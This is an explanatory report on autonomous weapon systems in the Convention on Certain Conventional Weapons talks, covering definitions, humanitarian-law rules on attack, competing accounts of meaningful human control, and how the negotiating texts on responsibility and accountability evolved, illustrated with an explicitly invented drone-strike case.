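# Meaningful Human Control and Legal Responsibility for Autonomous Weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

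## What are autonomous weapons, and what law governs them?

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. They agree that the law of armed conflict applies to AWS and that its duties fall on states and people, not on machines. They have settled far less about who is responsible when an AWS kills people whom the law protects, which rules determine that responsibility, and what proof is required.

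### Weapons that find their own targets

Autonomous weapons are defined by what they do, however simple or sophisticated they are. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, describes how they work. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure heat, movement, shape, weight or radio signals around it. The weapon compares these readings with a "target profile", a generalised description such as the radar signature of one type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. This process doesn't require artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, including landmines that go off under enough weight.

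Air defence systems are the standard modern example of autonomous weapons. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), the US Navy developed Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980 and that more than twenty other states have adopted. It searches for incoming missiles and aircraft, evaluates the threat, tracks the target, fires, and checks for a kill, with no input from its operator during the engagement. Israel Aerospace Industries' Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until its sensor detects an enemy radar, then dives into the radar and explodes. Some tanks carry active protection systems, which shoot down rockets just before impact, faster than a crew could react.

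Armed forces have so far tightly limited their use of most of these weapons. The ICRC reports that they typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and that almost all of them are supervised in real time by an operator who can intervene. Mines are an exception. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening as AI and drone swarms make it practical to attack more kinds of target in more kinds of place.

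The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the functional definition the "standard view", which the US Department of Defense, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch all share. For some years, however, the British Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". On that definition, Britain could say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not mean to develop any, as could almost every other country at the time.

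Autonomy in other functions does not make a system an AWS. A drone that steers itself to a target that a person has picked is not an AWS. Neither is a decision-support system, which is software that analyses data or recommends targets to a human who decides whether to attack.

An operator who sets a drone to attack rocket launchers has selected a category of target. The weapon then finds and strikes a particular object that matches, without anyone having looked at that object. As Sari notes, the usual assumption is that a human always defines the set of targets for an AWS. A definition that excluded every weapon with human-set parameters would therefore exclude Phalanx, Harpy and every other weapon that the talks are about. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft that states are negotiating in Geneva, expressly keeps a system within the definition even though an operator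 sets the parameters of the target.

The legal problems with autonomous weapons start with the operator's incomplete knowledge of the strike. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that these weapons are triggered partly by their surroundings, so people can decide to use force much earlier than with other weapons, based on assumptions about conditions at the time of the strike. The operator will not necessarily know the exact target, or where and when the weapon will hit it.

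CCW documents use the term *lethal* autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. The definition that states adopted in September 2026 covers systems that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The word "lethal" excludes fewer systems than it seems to. Lundgren and Wood observe that even a system built purely to shoot down missiles can kill when the debris falls on a town. Boulanin and colleagues prefer to drop the word, since whether anyone dies depends more on how people use a weapon than on its design.

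### The rules on attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight, regardless of who started it. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions, sets out IHL's rules on attack more fully than any other treaty. The United States and some other military powers have never ratified it, but its core rules on attack still bind them as customary law. Three of those rules recur throughout the debate on AWS.

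The first is distinction, which allows an attacker to target only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object becomes a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A tank qualifies by its nature, so its status lasts, but a bus may qualify only by its use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes. Its shape and heat signature stay the same throughout, so a target profile that relies on them cannot detect the change. People are even harder to classify, because a soldier gains protection at the moment of surrendering or collapsing from a wound. The ICRC therefore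 wants a ban on AWS that target people and a rule limiting other AWS to targets that are military objectives by nature. Earlier negotiating drafts included the rule on military objectives, but the 2026 text does not.

The rule of proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Some civilian deaths can therefore be lawful, and the law gives no formula for weighing them against military advantage. The test is what a reasonable commander would have expected with the information available at the time, not how many people the attack killed.

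Precautions are the practical steps that make it possible to follow the other two rules. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians where circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practicable at the time, given both military and humanitarian considerations.

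With a rifle or a guided bomb, the same few people usually take these steps in order. Sari shows how an AWS disturbs the sequence. An attacker must establish that a target is a military objective before weighing civilian harm against the value of destroying it, but with an AWS the particular target becomes known only after launch. The ICRC says commanders must assess every possible strike beforehand, over the whole area and period of operation, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. If they cannot, they must tighten the limits on the weapon or not use it. Sari disagrees about the timing, arguing that the duty to verify applies to the actual person or object the weapon selects, so part of that duty can be carried out only after launch.

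If a strike goes wrong, an inquiry based on the ICRC's reading would focus on what the commander could foresee at launch. One based on Sari's would also examine how the people and the machine divided the checking. Both readings rest on the idea of meaningful human control, the proposed requirement that humans understand and influence a weapon enough to judge its lawfulness and answer for it.

### Breaches, crimes and who answers

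A violation of IHL is any breach of its rules. A strike that kills civilians may not be a violation, depending on the facts. A war crime is a serious violation for which a person can be punished, and it requires a mental element, meaning intent, knowledge or, under some laws, recklessness. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. In wars between states, it is also a crime to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be *clearly* excessive, a higher threshold than the ordinary rule of proportionality. The statute lists no crime of failing to take precautions. If a headquarters skips a feasible check and bombs a farm by mistake, its state may have breached IHL without anyone there having committed a war crime.

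Responsibility and accountability are different, though diplomats tend to pair them. Under the December 2025 draft, states and individuals remain "responsible and accountable" for their decisions about LAWS. A person or state is responsible for a breach when the law attributes it to them, and accountable when they are made to answer for it through investigation, punishment, reparation or some other process. A government can be responsible for an unlawful strike and never open an inquiry or pay anyone. It can also pay a bereaved family while admitting no breach.

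Lawyers speak of an accountability gap when an AWS causes unlawful harm and nobody can be held to account for it. Some gaps would arise from a lack of evidence. Boulanin and colleagues argue that people must be able to trace what an AWS did back to the humans concerned, because otherwise nobody can assess the responsibility of a state or an individual, let alone impose it.

The law offers several routes, and a single strike can open more than one:

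- State responsibility: a state answers for breaches of international law attributable to it, and owes reparation for the harm.
- Individual criminal responsibility: a person stands trial for a war crime and faces punishment.
- Command responsibility: a superior is liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates.
- Civil liability: victims sue for compensation, usually in a national court, and the defendant may be a state or a company.

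### The CCW and its consensus rule

The CCW entered into force in 1983 and has 128 parties. The main treaty deals with scope and procedure. Almost all the rules on particular weapons are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols, and each protocol binds only the states that have accepted it. A sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, would also bind only the states that accepted it. Campaigners and the ICRC often cite the fourth protocol, of 1995, because states used it to prohibit blinding laser weapons before armies had used them widely.

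The Convention's parties put autonomous weapons on their agenda in 2013. They held informal meetings of experts in each of the next three years, and at the end of 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* explains that the group is open to every party, to states outside the treaty, and to international and non-governmental organisations. This makes it a diplomatic conference attended by some experts rather than a small panel of specialists. It meets rarely. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists ten days of sessions for 2026, five in March and five around the start of September.

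Since 2024 the group's task has been to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which means drafting the contents of an agreement while leaving open whether it would be a treaty or something weaker. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, developed these elements through successive drafts known as the rolling text, and the group adopted the resulting report on 4 September 2026. The report is not binding, and the parties to the convention decide what to do with it at their meetings and at a review conference held every five years or so.

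The parties decide by consensus at both levels. A proposal passes if no party objects, so one government can block it. *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, quotes the group's mandate as requiring it to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". The coalition complained when the parties included this requirement. The December 2025 draft opens with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a state that objects to a single paragraph, or even a phrase, can hold up the rest of the text.

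On the opening day of the Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, Russia blocked adoption of the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By that week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a legally binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That would have been enough under majority voting, but the United States and Russia were among those opposed, and the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The parties instead gave the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding until the drafting is done.

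Because the GGE agrees its texts by consensus, they are good evidence of what no government was willing to block, but weaker evidence that all governments understood the words the same way. Earlier drafts described a LAWS as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technology. The September 2026 report replaced that phrase with "operating together", which the chair told delegates meant the same but avoided terms that they might read differently. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, Sari doubts that the meaning is unchanged. The looser wording could cover a whole network of sensors and computers whose components change from one strike to the next.

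### An invented case

The following case is invented; call it the lorry case.

In winter, an army sends twelve autonomous drones to destroy rocket launchers in a 10 km by 10 km area, where they operate for 90 minutes. In tests the previous summer, the drones mistook 2% of civilian lorries for launchers. The army expects about 40 civilian lorries in the area during the mission. One of the drones hits a civilian lorry and kills nine civilians.

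## What does meaningful human control require?

In the lorry case, people chose the type of target, the area and the time, but not the specific lorry. Whether they had meaningful human control over the strike depends on the definition, and the term's advocates have proposed several.

### From a campaign paper to Geneva

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons. In April 2013 it published a paper on British policy towards autonomous weapons, and it went on to call for such control over *individual attacks*. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) reports that the phrase was already a major theme by May 2014, when the CCW's parties held their first informal meeting on autonomous weapons.

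The vagueness of the term "meaningful human control" helped it spread. In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini credit it with "constructive ambiguity" because governments that disagreed about a ban, or about where automation ends and autonomy begins, could still discuss how much control people should keep. They also thought it was still "little more than an empty box".

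Horowitz and Scharre found that supporters of meaningful human control disagreed about its legal status. Some treat it as a guide to designing and using weapons so that soldiers can obey existing law. Others treat it as an additional rule that would make a weapon without such control illegal, even if its use complied with every other rule of war. Much of the later debate in Geneva has been about whether agreeing to a phrase like this would mean accepting that additional rule.

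### What the main accounts would demand of a Harpy

The differences are easiest to see with a single weapon. The newer version of the Harpy, an Israeli drone that dives into radars, can search an area for up to nine hours without human intervention after activation, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). Suppose an air force sends one to destroy air defence radars in a region that also contains villages.

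Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote an early account for CCW delegates in 2016. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control. They list four elements of control, each of which would place a demand on the Harpy's users or makers:

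- **Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.** Engineers would have to establish how the radar seeker behaves, including when it malfunctions.
- **Accurate information for the user** about the goal, the weapon and the setting. The officer who launches the Harpy would need to know which radars are in the region, including civilian ones, and what stands next to them.
- **Timely human action, and a capacity for timely intervention.** The officer's information must still be relevant when the weapon acts on it, which is a lot to ask of a nine-hour flight.
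- **Accountability to a certain standard.** Identifiable people would have to know in advance that they will face consequences.

Roff and Moyes accept that another system or process, rather than a person, might intervene where a weapon works faster than people can.

Horowitz and Scharre require less. They say operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. The weapon must also be properly designed and tested, and the operators properly trained. Horowitz and Scharre do not expressly require a power to intervene after launch, so a Harpy could meet their standard if the air force had surveyed the region well. Their benchmark is existing practice, in which they regard a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range as having meaningful control, even though the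 pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract account in 2018, with two conditions called tracking and tracing. *Tracking* means that the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose an air force wants to destroy a radar because it guides missiles, but has reason to hold back if a family is sheltering beside it. A Harpy homes in on the radar's signal whether or not the family is there. To meet the condition, people would have to plan the mission around that limitation, for instance by confining the weapon to an area where they know no civilians are present.

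*Tracing* means being able to follow the outcome back to at least one person, in design or in use, who understands both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects. If the engineer knows the seeker's weaknesses but the commander knows only that the manufacturer called it reliable, tracing can fail even though both are competent. Tracing is the part of the account that bears most directly on law, because this failure can occur even when many people are involved.

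Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the search for one standard that fits every weapon. In their model, humans must always fill three roles: a fail-safe that stops a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, a person to whom the law can attribute a breach, and a moral agent who takes the decisions about life and property. How much control this takes depends on what the mission is, where it takes place and how the weapon works. They adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

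1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks while a human supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks within the mission set at activation, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and states could agree on exceptions by treaty. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept level 4 for Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. They would require at least level 3 for a South Korean sentry robot on the border with the North, because a human has to check whether a person is surrendering. Loitering is one of the features that favour restricting a weapon to levels 1 and 2. A Harpy that searches alone for nine hours operates at level 5, so under this model the air force could use it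 only if a human chose its targets.

### Control before launch and control during the attack

The accounts diverge most on how far planning can replace supervision. An operator can exercise control during an attack by watching the weapon, approving or vetoing its strikes, or recalling it. Commanders can also exercise control beforehand by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration, and the number of strikes the weapon may make before a human has to reauthorise it.

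The effect of such limits can be roughly calculated in the lorry case. If a drone examines each of the 40 civilian lorries once, a 2% error rate gives an expected 0.8 mistaken identifications and, if the errors are independent, about a 55% chance of at least one. Cutting the area to 5 km by 5 km leaves about ten lorries, assuming they are evenly spread, and lowers the chance to about 18%. These figures assume that the error rate from the summer tests holds in winter. Limiting each drone to a single strike would cap the damage but would not prevent the first mistake. A limit on target type would not have prevented the error, because the army had already confined the drones to rocket launchers, which are military objectives by nature, and the drone mistook a lorry for one.

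Amoroso and Tamburrini see a further weakness in human control at the planning stage, which the Netherlands once defended as a "wider loop". Such control works when the planners already know the particular target, but it works badly when a weapon searches for targets of opportunity, because the conditions that justified the launch may have changed by the time it finds one.

Time also limits what supervision can achieve. Singapore's delegate pointed out in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a debate in the GGE's final week, that air defence crews may have only seconds, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. This is a problem for Amoroso and Tamburrini, who accept Iron Dome because a human can abort. If nobody can realistically use that veto, the better justification for Iron Dome is that it fires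 at rockets rather than people, a limit its makers and users set long before any attack.

Norway's answer to Singapore gets closest to reconciling the two kinds of control. Its delegate argued that people need not control the weapon constantly, but that whenever the law requires a judgement, they must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that time. Attackers have a duty of constant care for civilians, which can mean reassessing an attack as circumstances change. On that view, 90 minutes with no means of recall is acceptable only if nothing relevant is likely to change in that time.

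### The ICRC's effects and Washington's judgement

Besides its proposed limits on targets, the ICRC wants to prohibit AWS whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and to make control measures compulsory for the rest. In the title of its statement of 18 November 2026, the ICRC still urges states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force" (ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, 2026). But its delegate told the GGE that existing law requires people to control a weapon's *effects* in a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them, and does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself.

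The American standard is set out in Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the GGE, the United States explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. The United States has resisted the word "control" ever since. In March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

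The two standards overlap more than the argument over vocabulary suggests. Neither requires a person to approve each strike, and both allow for decisions made before launch. Pakistan's delegate noted in September that the United States had itself proposed that people give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control. Pakistan attributed the disagreement to the difference between care, which is a standard of conduct, and capacity, which is an ability to act. The delegate said a diligent commander could meet a standard of care "whatever the system was capable of doing".

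This difference could decide the inquiry in the lorry case. Under a test of good faith and care, investigators would ask whether the commander read the test results and weighed them honestly. Under the ICRC's approach, they would also ask whether anyone could reliably anticipate what the drones would do in winter. If nobody could, the launch was wrong, however conscientious the commander had been. The ICRC's test is harder to satisfy by reviewing the evidence only as a formality, but it gives an army less freedom in an emergency, when it may have to use a weapon it has not tested in local conditions.

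### How the CCW's wording changed

The GGE has gone through several formulas for the human role:

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| GGE report, 2023 | "control" |
| Draft of November 2024 | "human control and judgement" |
| Drafts of 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| Draft report, July 2026 | "human judgement and control" |
| Report adopted in September 2026 | "control and human judgement" |

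The November 2024 wording, recorded by Digital Watch, restored the word "human", which the 2023 report had left out, and put it before both nouns. In 2025 the compromise term was "context-appropriate". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* says that in a consultation that year, the chair asked delegates whether the term acknowledged that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selected a target. Delegates were still debating its meaning that September. The CCW GGE on LAWS kept the phrase in its December 2025 draft.

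In the last week of talks the chair suggested reversing the order. He moved the contextual factors, such as the operational setting and the weapon's capabilities, to a separate paragraph, and listed measures for exercising control and judgement in another. The measures under debate were:

- an assessment of legal and ethical considerations, under a responsible chain of command and control;
- the ability to limit the types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of the operation;
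- a bar on modifications that no human has carried out or authorised.

Pakistan also counted the ability to deactivate the weapon as a form of human control. The chair's version dropped an explicit limit on the number of engagements, on the theory that "scale" covers it. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked for the limit to be restored. Norway argued that making a weapon stop for fresh authorisation after a set number of strikes keeps its behaviour close to what the commander intended.

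Delegates disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. The ICRC called them a minimum that every AWS needs, and noted that they prescribe no particular size of area or length of mission. Israel called them "practical tools" for some circumstances and wanted to add the words "where appropriate", while Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Norway praised the chair's introductory sentence because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That wording leaves unresolved whether an army would be legally required, for example, to limit its drones' mission to 90 minutes.

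Delegates spent hours on changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", which made "human" apply only to "judgement" instead of to both nouns. Israel had objected that the older phrase could easily be read as requiring ongoing human control of the weapon. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that an armed force needs. Pakistan worried that "control" without "human" could imply that a machine might control itself.

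To reassure the doubters, the chair added that human beings exercise the control, directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the attack's anticipated effects that it will comply with the law. Greece accepted the new order because of this addition. Norway and Pakistan objected that the proviso suggested a determination before activation was enough. They preferred Ireland's wording, under which people would also retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement during the operation. Singapore thought this implied constant control and was unworkable. On 3 September the chair told delegates that he had adjusted the whole package to strike a balance, according to that day's United Nations transcript, and he sent it to an informal meeting that evening.

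The group adopted the report the next night. A week later, he presented it to the review conference's preparatory committee. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he described a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, with measures attached. Before the adoption, Türkiye said that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control (United Nations transcript, 4 September). Austria complained that a few delegations had brought in "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nonetheless judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

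The report is not binding, so the new word order changed no one's legal duties, but it did change what a government can plausibly claim. An army that relies on a geographic limit in the software and an automatic abort function can now describe both as "control", and point to a commander's assessment before launch as the "human judgement". Under the 2025 wording, it would have had to explain how that control was human.

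### Does responsibility depend on control?

Many delegations defend human control as the thing that makes responsibility possible. Panama's delegate told the GGE that the concept was necessary to determine who would be legally responsible for a violation or a war crime. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots maintained that meaningful responsibility and accountability "can only be possible" with meaningful human control over weapons. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

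1. Somebody should answer for an unlawful attack.
2. It is fair to hold a person responsible for harm only if they could foresee it and influence whether it happened.
3. When an AWS causes the harm, people have that foresight and influence only if they have meaningful control over the weapon.
4. So without meaningful human control, nobody can fairly answer for the attack.

The second premise is persuasive for blame and punishment but less so for state responsibility, because a state can answer for the conduct of its armed forces without any individual being at fault.

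The third premise is too strong. A commander who launches drones knowing that nobody can predict what they will hit cannot control the drones but does control the decision to launch them. The commander can be blamed for that decision precisely because the drones are uncontrollable. Otherwise an officer could escape responsibility by choosing the least controllable weapon. The argument is more convincing where people reasonably *believed* that they had control. If the tests looked sound, nobody at any stage suspected that winter would matter, and the drones then failed because of snow, there may be no one it would be fair to blame. Individual responsibility therefore requires some control, but control over the decision to use the weapon can be enough.

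Good human control does not guarantee that anyone will be held responsible. Even if the commander in the lorry case had set every limit, known the error rate and kept the power to recall the drones, a prosecutor would still have to prove the mental element of a war crime, and an investigator would need records of what the drone detected. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect defendants to plead their limited role in the decision, the complexity of the system and its unpredictable behaviour in battle, and each plea can be true even of a person who had some control.

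A requirement of control can also put responsibility on the wrong person. If the lorry case included an operator who watched all twelve drones and had five seconds to veto each strike, this would formally count as level 4 supervision. But the operator would usually trust the machine, a tendency researchers call automation bias, and would have no time to check it. After the nine deaths, an inquiry could truthfully find that the operator could have pressed "abort". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system over which they had little influence, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a collision.

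Amoroso and Tamburrini call one of their three human roles "accountability attractor", which could be read as describing that operator, who takes the blame without having real control. But their model also requires the same humans to act as a fail-safe, and for that they need training, usable information and an explanation of why the machine has picked a target. The five-second veto meets none of these requirements. An inquiry that applied the model properly would focus less on the operator than on whoever assigned one person to twelve drones.

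### Ekelhof and Shany

Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, argued in 2019 that the debate misunderstands control, because ordinary targeting already spreads it over many people. Intelligence analysts identify a target, planners choose the weapon, lawyers advise and a commander approves. A pilot may then release a guided bomb at coordinates that others supplied, unable to see the target building through cloud. If meaningful control requires the person who releases the weapon to understand and decide everything, this pilot lacks it even though the bomb is not autonomous.

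Ekelhof's objection is a good one against any definition that looks only at the last operator, but it is weaker against the versions that matter in Geneva today. Roff and Moyes already extend control to design and training before a war and to accountability after it, and the ICRC's test of effects can cover everyone who plans an attack. The people who share control over the pilot's bomb have also all worked on one known building, whereas with an AWS they share control over a category of targets, and nobody has worked on the particular object that the weapon will hit. Shared control of the kind Ekelhof describes does make responsibility harder to establish, because the more people contribute, the more likely it is that none of them knew enough to be at fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition addresses this by requiring that at least one person understand both the system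 and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

The international lawyer Yuval Shany makes a more basic complaint, that the concept distracts from the real issue. One argument for this view is that civilians need weapons that don't hit them, whoever controls those weapons. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested that machines might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers, since they feel no fear or anger and programmers can make them cautious about firing, although he acknowledged "daunting problems" in getting them to recognise targets. If an autonomous drone mistook 1% of lorries for launchers and human crews mistook 3%, requiring human crews would lead to more deaths.

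Advocates of control can accept the arithmetic and still question where the 1% comes from. An error rate describes a weapon under test conditions, so somebody has to notice when conditions have changed and be able to stop the mission. Horowitz and Scharre add that a faulty autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets, so a low average error rate may hide a rare disaster. These replies justify control as a way to protect civilians, so performance has to count as evidence of whether the control works. Shany's complaint applies more strongly to the negotiations themselves. In the week when delegates argued over which noun should follow "human", the chair deleted the paragraph against manufacturing or acquiring weapons that nobody could use lawfully, because delegates could not agree on "shall" or "should".

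## What do the CCW texts say about responsibility?

Delegates also argued over verbs in the paragraphs on responsibility. They have rewritten those paragraphs many times since 2018, mostly using three stock phrases: accountability "cannot be transferred to machines"; weapons operate within "a responsible chain of human command and control"; and responsibility is a matter for "the entire life cycle" of a weapon, from early design to retirement. No government argues for making machines accountable. The life-cycle language has met more resistance, and it was weakened in the final week of talks in September 2026.

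### The guiding principles

The informal meetings of 2014 to 2016 settled nothing about responsibility. Their chairs summarised the discussions in a personal capacity. The participants' only agreement on the subject came in 2016, when they included legal and political responsibility and accountability among the many topics a formal group could examine.

The GGE produced the first agreed wording in 2018, in a list of ten "possible guiding principles". It added an eleventh in 2019, on how people and machines interact, and the CCW's parties endorsed the whole set that November. Two of the eleven deal directly with responsibility:

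- **Principle (b):** human responsibility "must be retained" when weapons are used, because a machine cannot take over accountability. This "should be considered" at every stage of a weapon's life cycle.
- **Principle (d):** accountability for "developing, deploying and using" any emerging weapon system "must be ensured" in accordance with international law, including by operating it within a responsible chain of human command and control.

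Both sentences are in the passive voice and don't specify who must retain responsibility or ensure accountability. Principle (d) is still broad. In 2019 every party to the CCW accepted that accountability "must" be ensured for *developing* a weapon, which goes further than most later drafts.

Principle (b) also gives a reason: humans keep responsibility because machines cannot take on accountability. This means that nobody can excuse a strike by blaming the drone. It doesn't follow that some human is responsible for every bad strike. Avalanches cannot take on accountability either, and there are avalanche deaths for which no human is accountable.

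The phrase about command draws on an older idea found in the Hague Regulations of 1907, under which militia members qualify as lawful fighters only if, among other things, their commander is responsible for them. "Responsible" here refers to an organised hierarchy with orders and discipline, not to guilt. A properly run drone unit would therefore satisfy the phrase even in the lorry case, where it killed nine civilians.

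Elsewhere in the 2019 report, delegates named states, parties to an armed conflict, and individuals as bearers of responsibility. All three reappear in every later draft. Delegates also agreed that states must ensure *individual responsibility* for the use of these weapons. By December 2025 the wording had changed to "individual accountability", which later caused some trouble.

### The reports of 2022 and 2023

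The next addition, in the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), affirmed that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act (a breach of international law attributable to it), including one that involves these weapons. The report adds that the humans who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL.

All of this was existing law. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, had set out the rule on wrongful acts in 2001, and the rule applies to autonomous weapons whether or not the CCW mentions it. But mentioning the rule connected autonomous weapons to a developed body of rules with consequences, including reparation. The later accountability paragraphs contain no equivalent sentence.

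In 2023 delegates agreed that states must ensure compliance with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle and should, when necessary, limit its targets and operations and train its operators. The guiding principle had used only "should" when referring to the life cycle. The 2023 duty was to comply with the law at each stage, and delegates did not specify who is responsible if a failure at an early stage leads to deaths at a later one.

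### Box V

The chair organised the rolling text into five boxes and put accountability in the last, Box V. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a full draft of 26 November 2024, an update of 12 May 2025, and partial revisions in March and September 2025. The partial revisions all concerned Boxes I to III, which cover the definition of the weapons, the applicable law, and prohibitions and human control. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that the chair reissued the same three boxes in the middle of the March 2026 session. Delegates also discussed Box V, but for much less time.

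The draft of 18 December 2025 merged the box's second paragraph with the former third and fourth, leaving five paragraphs, according to Acheson (2026) in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*.

Under the GGE on LAWS's December draft, states, parties to armed conflict and individuals "remain at all times responsible and accountable" for their decisions with regard to LAWS. "Parties to armed conflict" includes organised armed groups, such as rebel forces. The list omits companies, so it covers a manufacturer's engineers and executives as individuals but not the manufacturer itself. The paragraph does not use "must". Its main verb, "remain", presents this responsibility as existing law, while a separate sentence lists the life cycle as something states "should" consider.

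States "must ensure individual accountability" for means or methods of warfare involving the use of LAWS, including by operating them within a responsible chain of human command and control. The qualifier "in accordance with their obligations under IHL" ties this duty to what states already owe, such as prosecuting grave breaches, the most serious violations listed in the Geneva Conventions. This makes it hard to read the duty literally, as requiring a state to hold somebody to account after every unlawful strike, even when nobody was at fault. The paragraph is also narrower than the guiding principle it is based on, because it mentions only use and no longer development.

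To promote responsibility and accountability, states "should" provide interfaces that people can understand, guidance consistent with IHL, and training in what the weapon can and cannot do. Stop Killer Robots welcomed these measures as part of meaningful human control. Training also makes it harder for officers to plead ignorance of the weapon's limits after an attack.

States "must take all appropriate steps" to prevent and suppress violations of international law relating to LAWS "by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction". Nearly the same wording was already in the CCW's protocol on mines and booby traps, as amended in 1996.

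**Investigation.** States "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigation, reporting and appropriate action after incidents that "may involve violations of IHL". Of the five paragraphs, this one would have mattered most to the families in the lorry case. The duty applies once an incident may involve a violation, so an army could not wait for evidence of a crime before investigating the nine deaths.

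The draft mentions armed groups only in its opening paragraph, and every duty that follows falls on states. A rebel commander "remains responsible" under the draft, but the draft does not require the rebel force to conduct training or investigations.

### The last week

In June 2026, the chair circulated a version without the boxes. He put that text into a draft report on 7 July and offered further suggestions on 11 August, according to the UN (2026) transcript of the session's opening day. On the morning of 3 September he issued a revised draft, and delegates went through the responsibility paragraphs that afternoon. That wording is still a draft, because delegates could change it in closed talks the following night.

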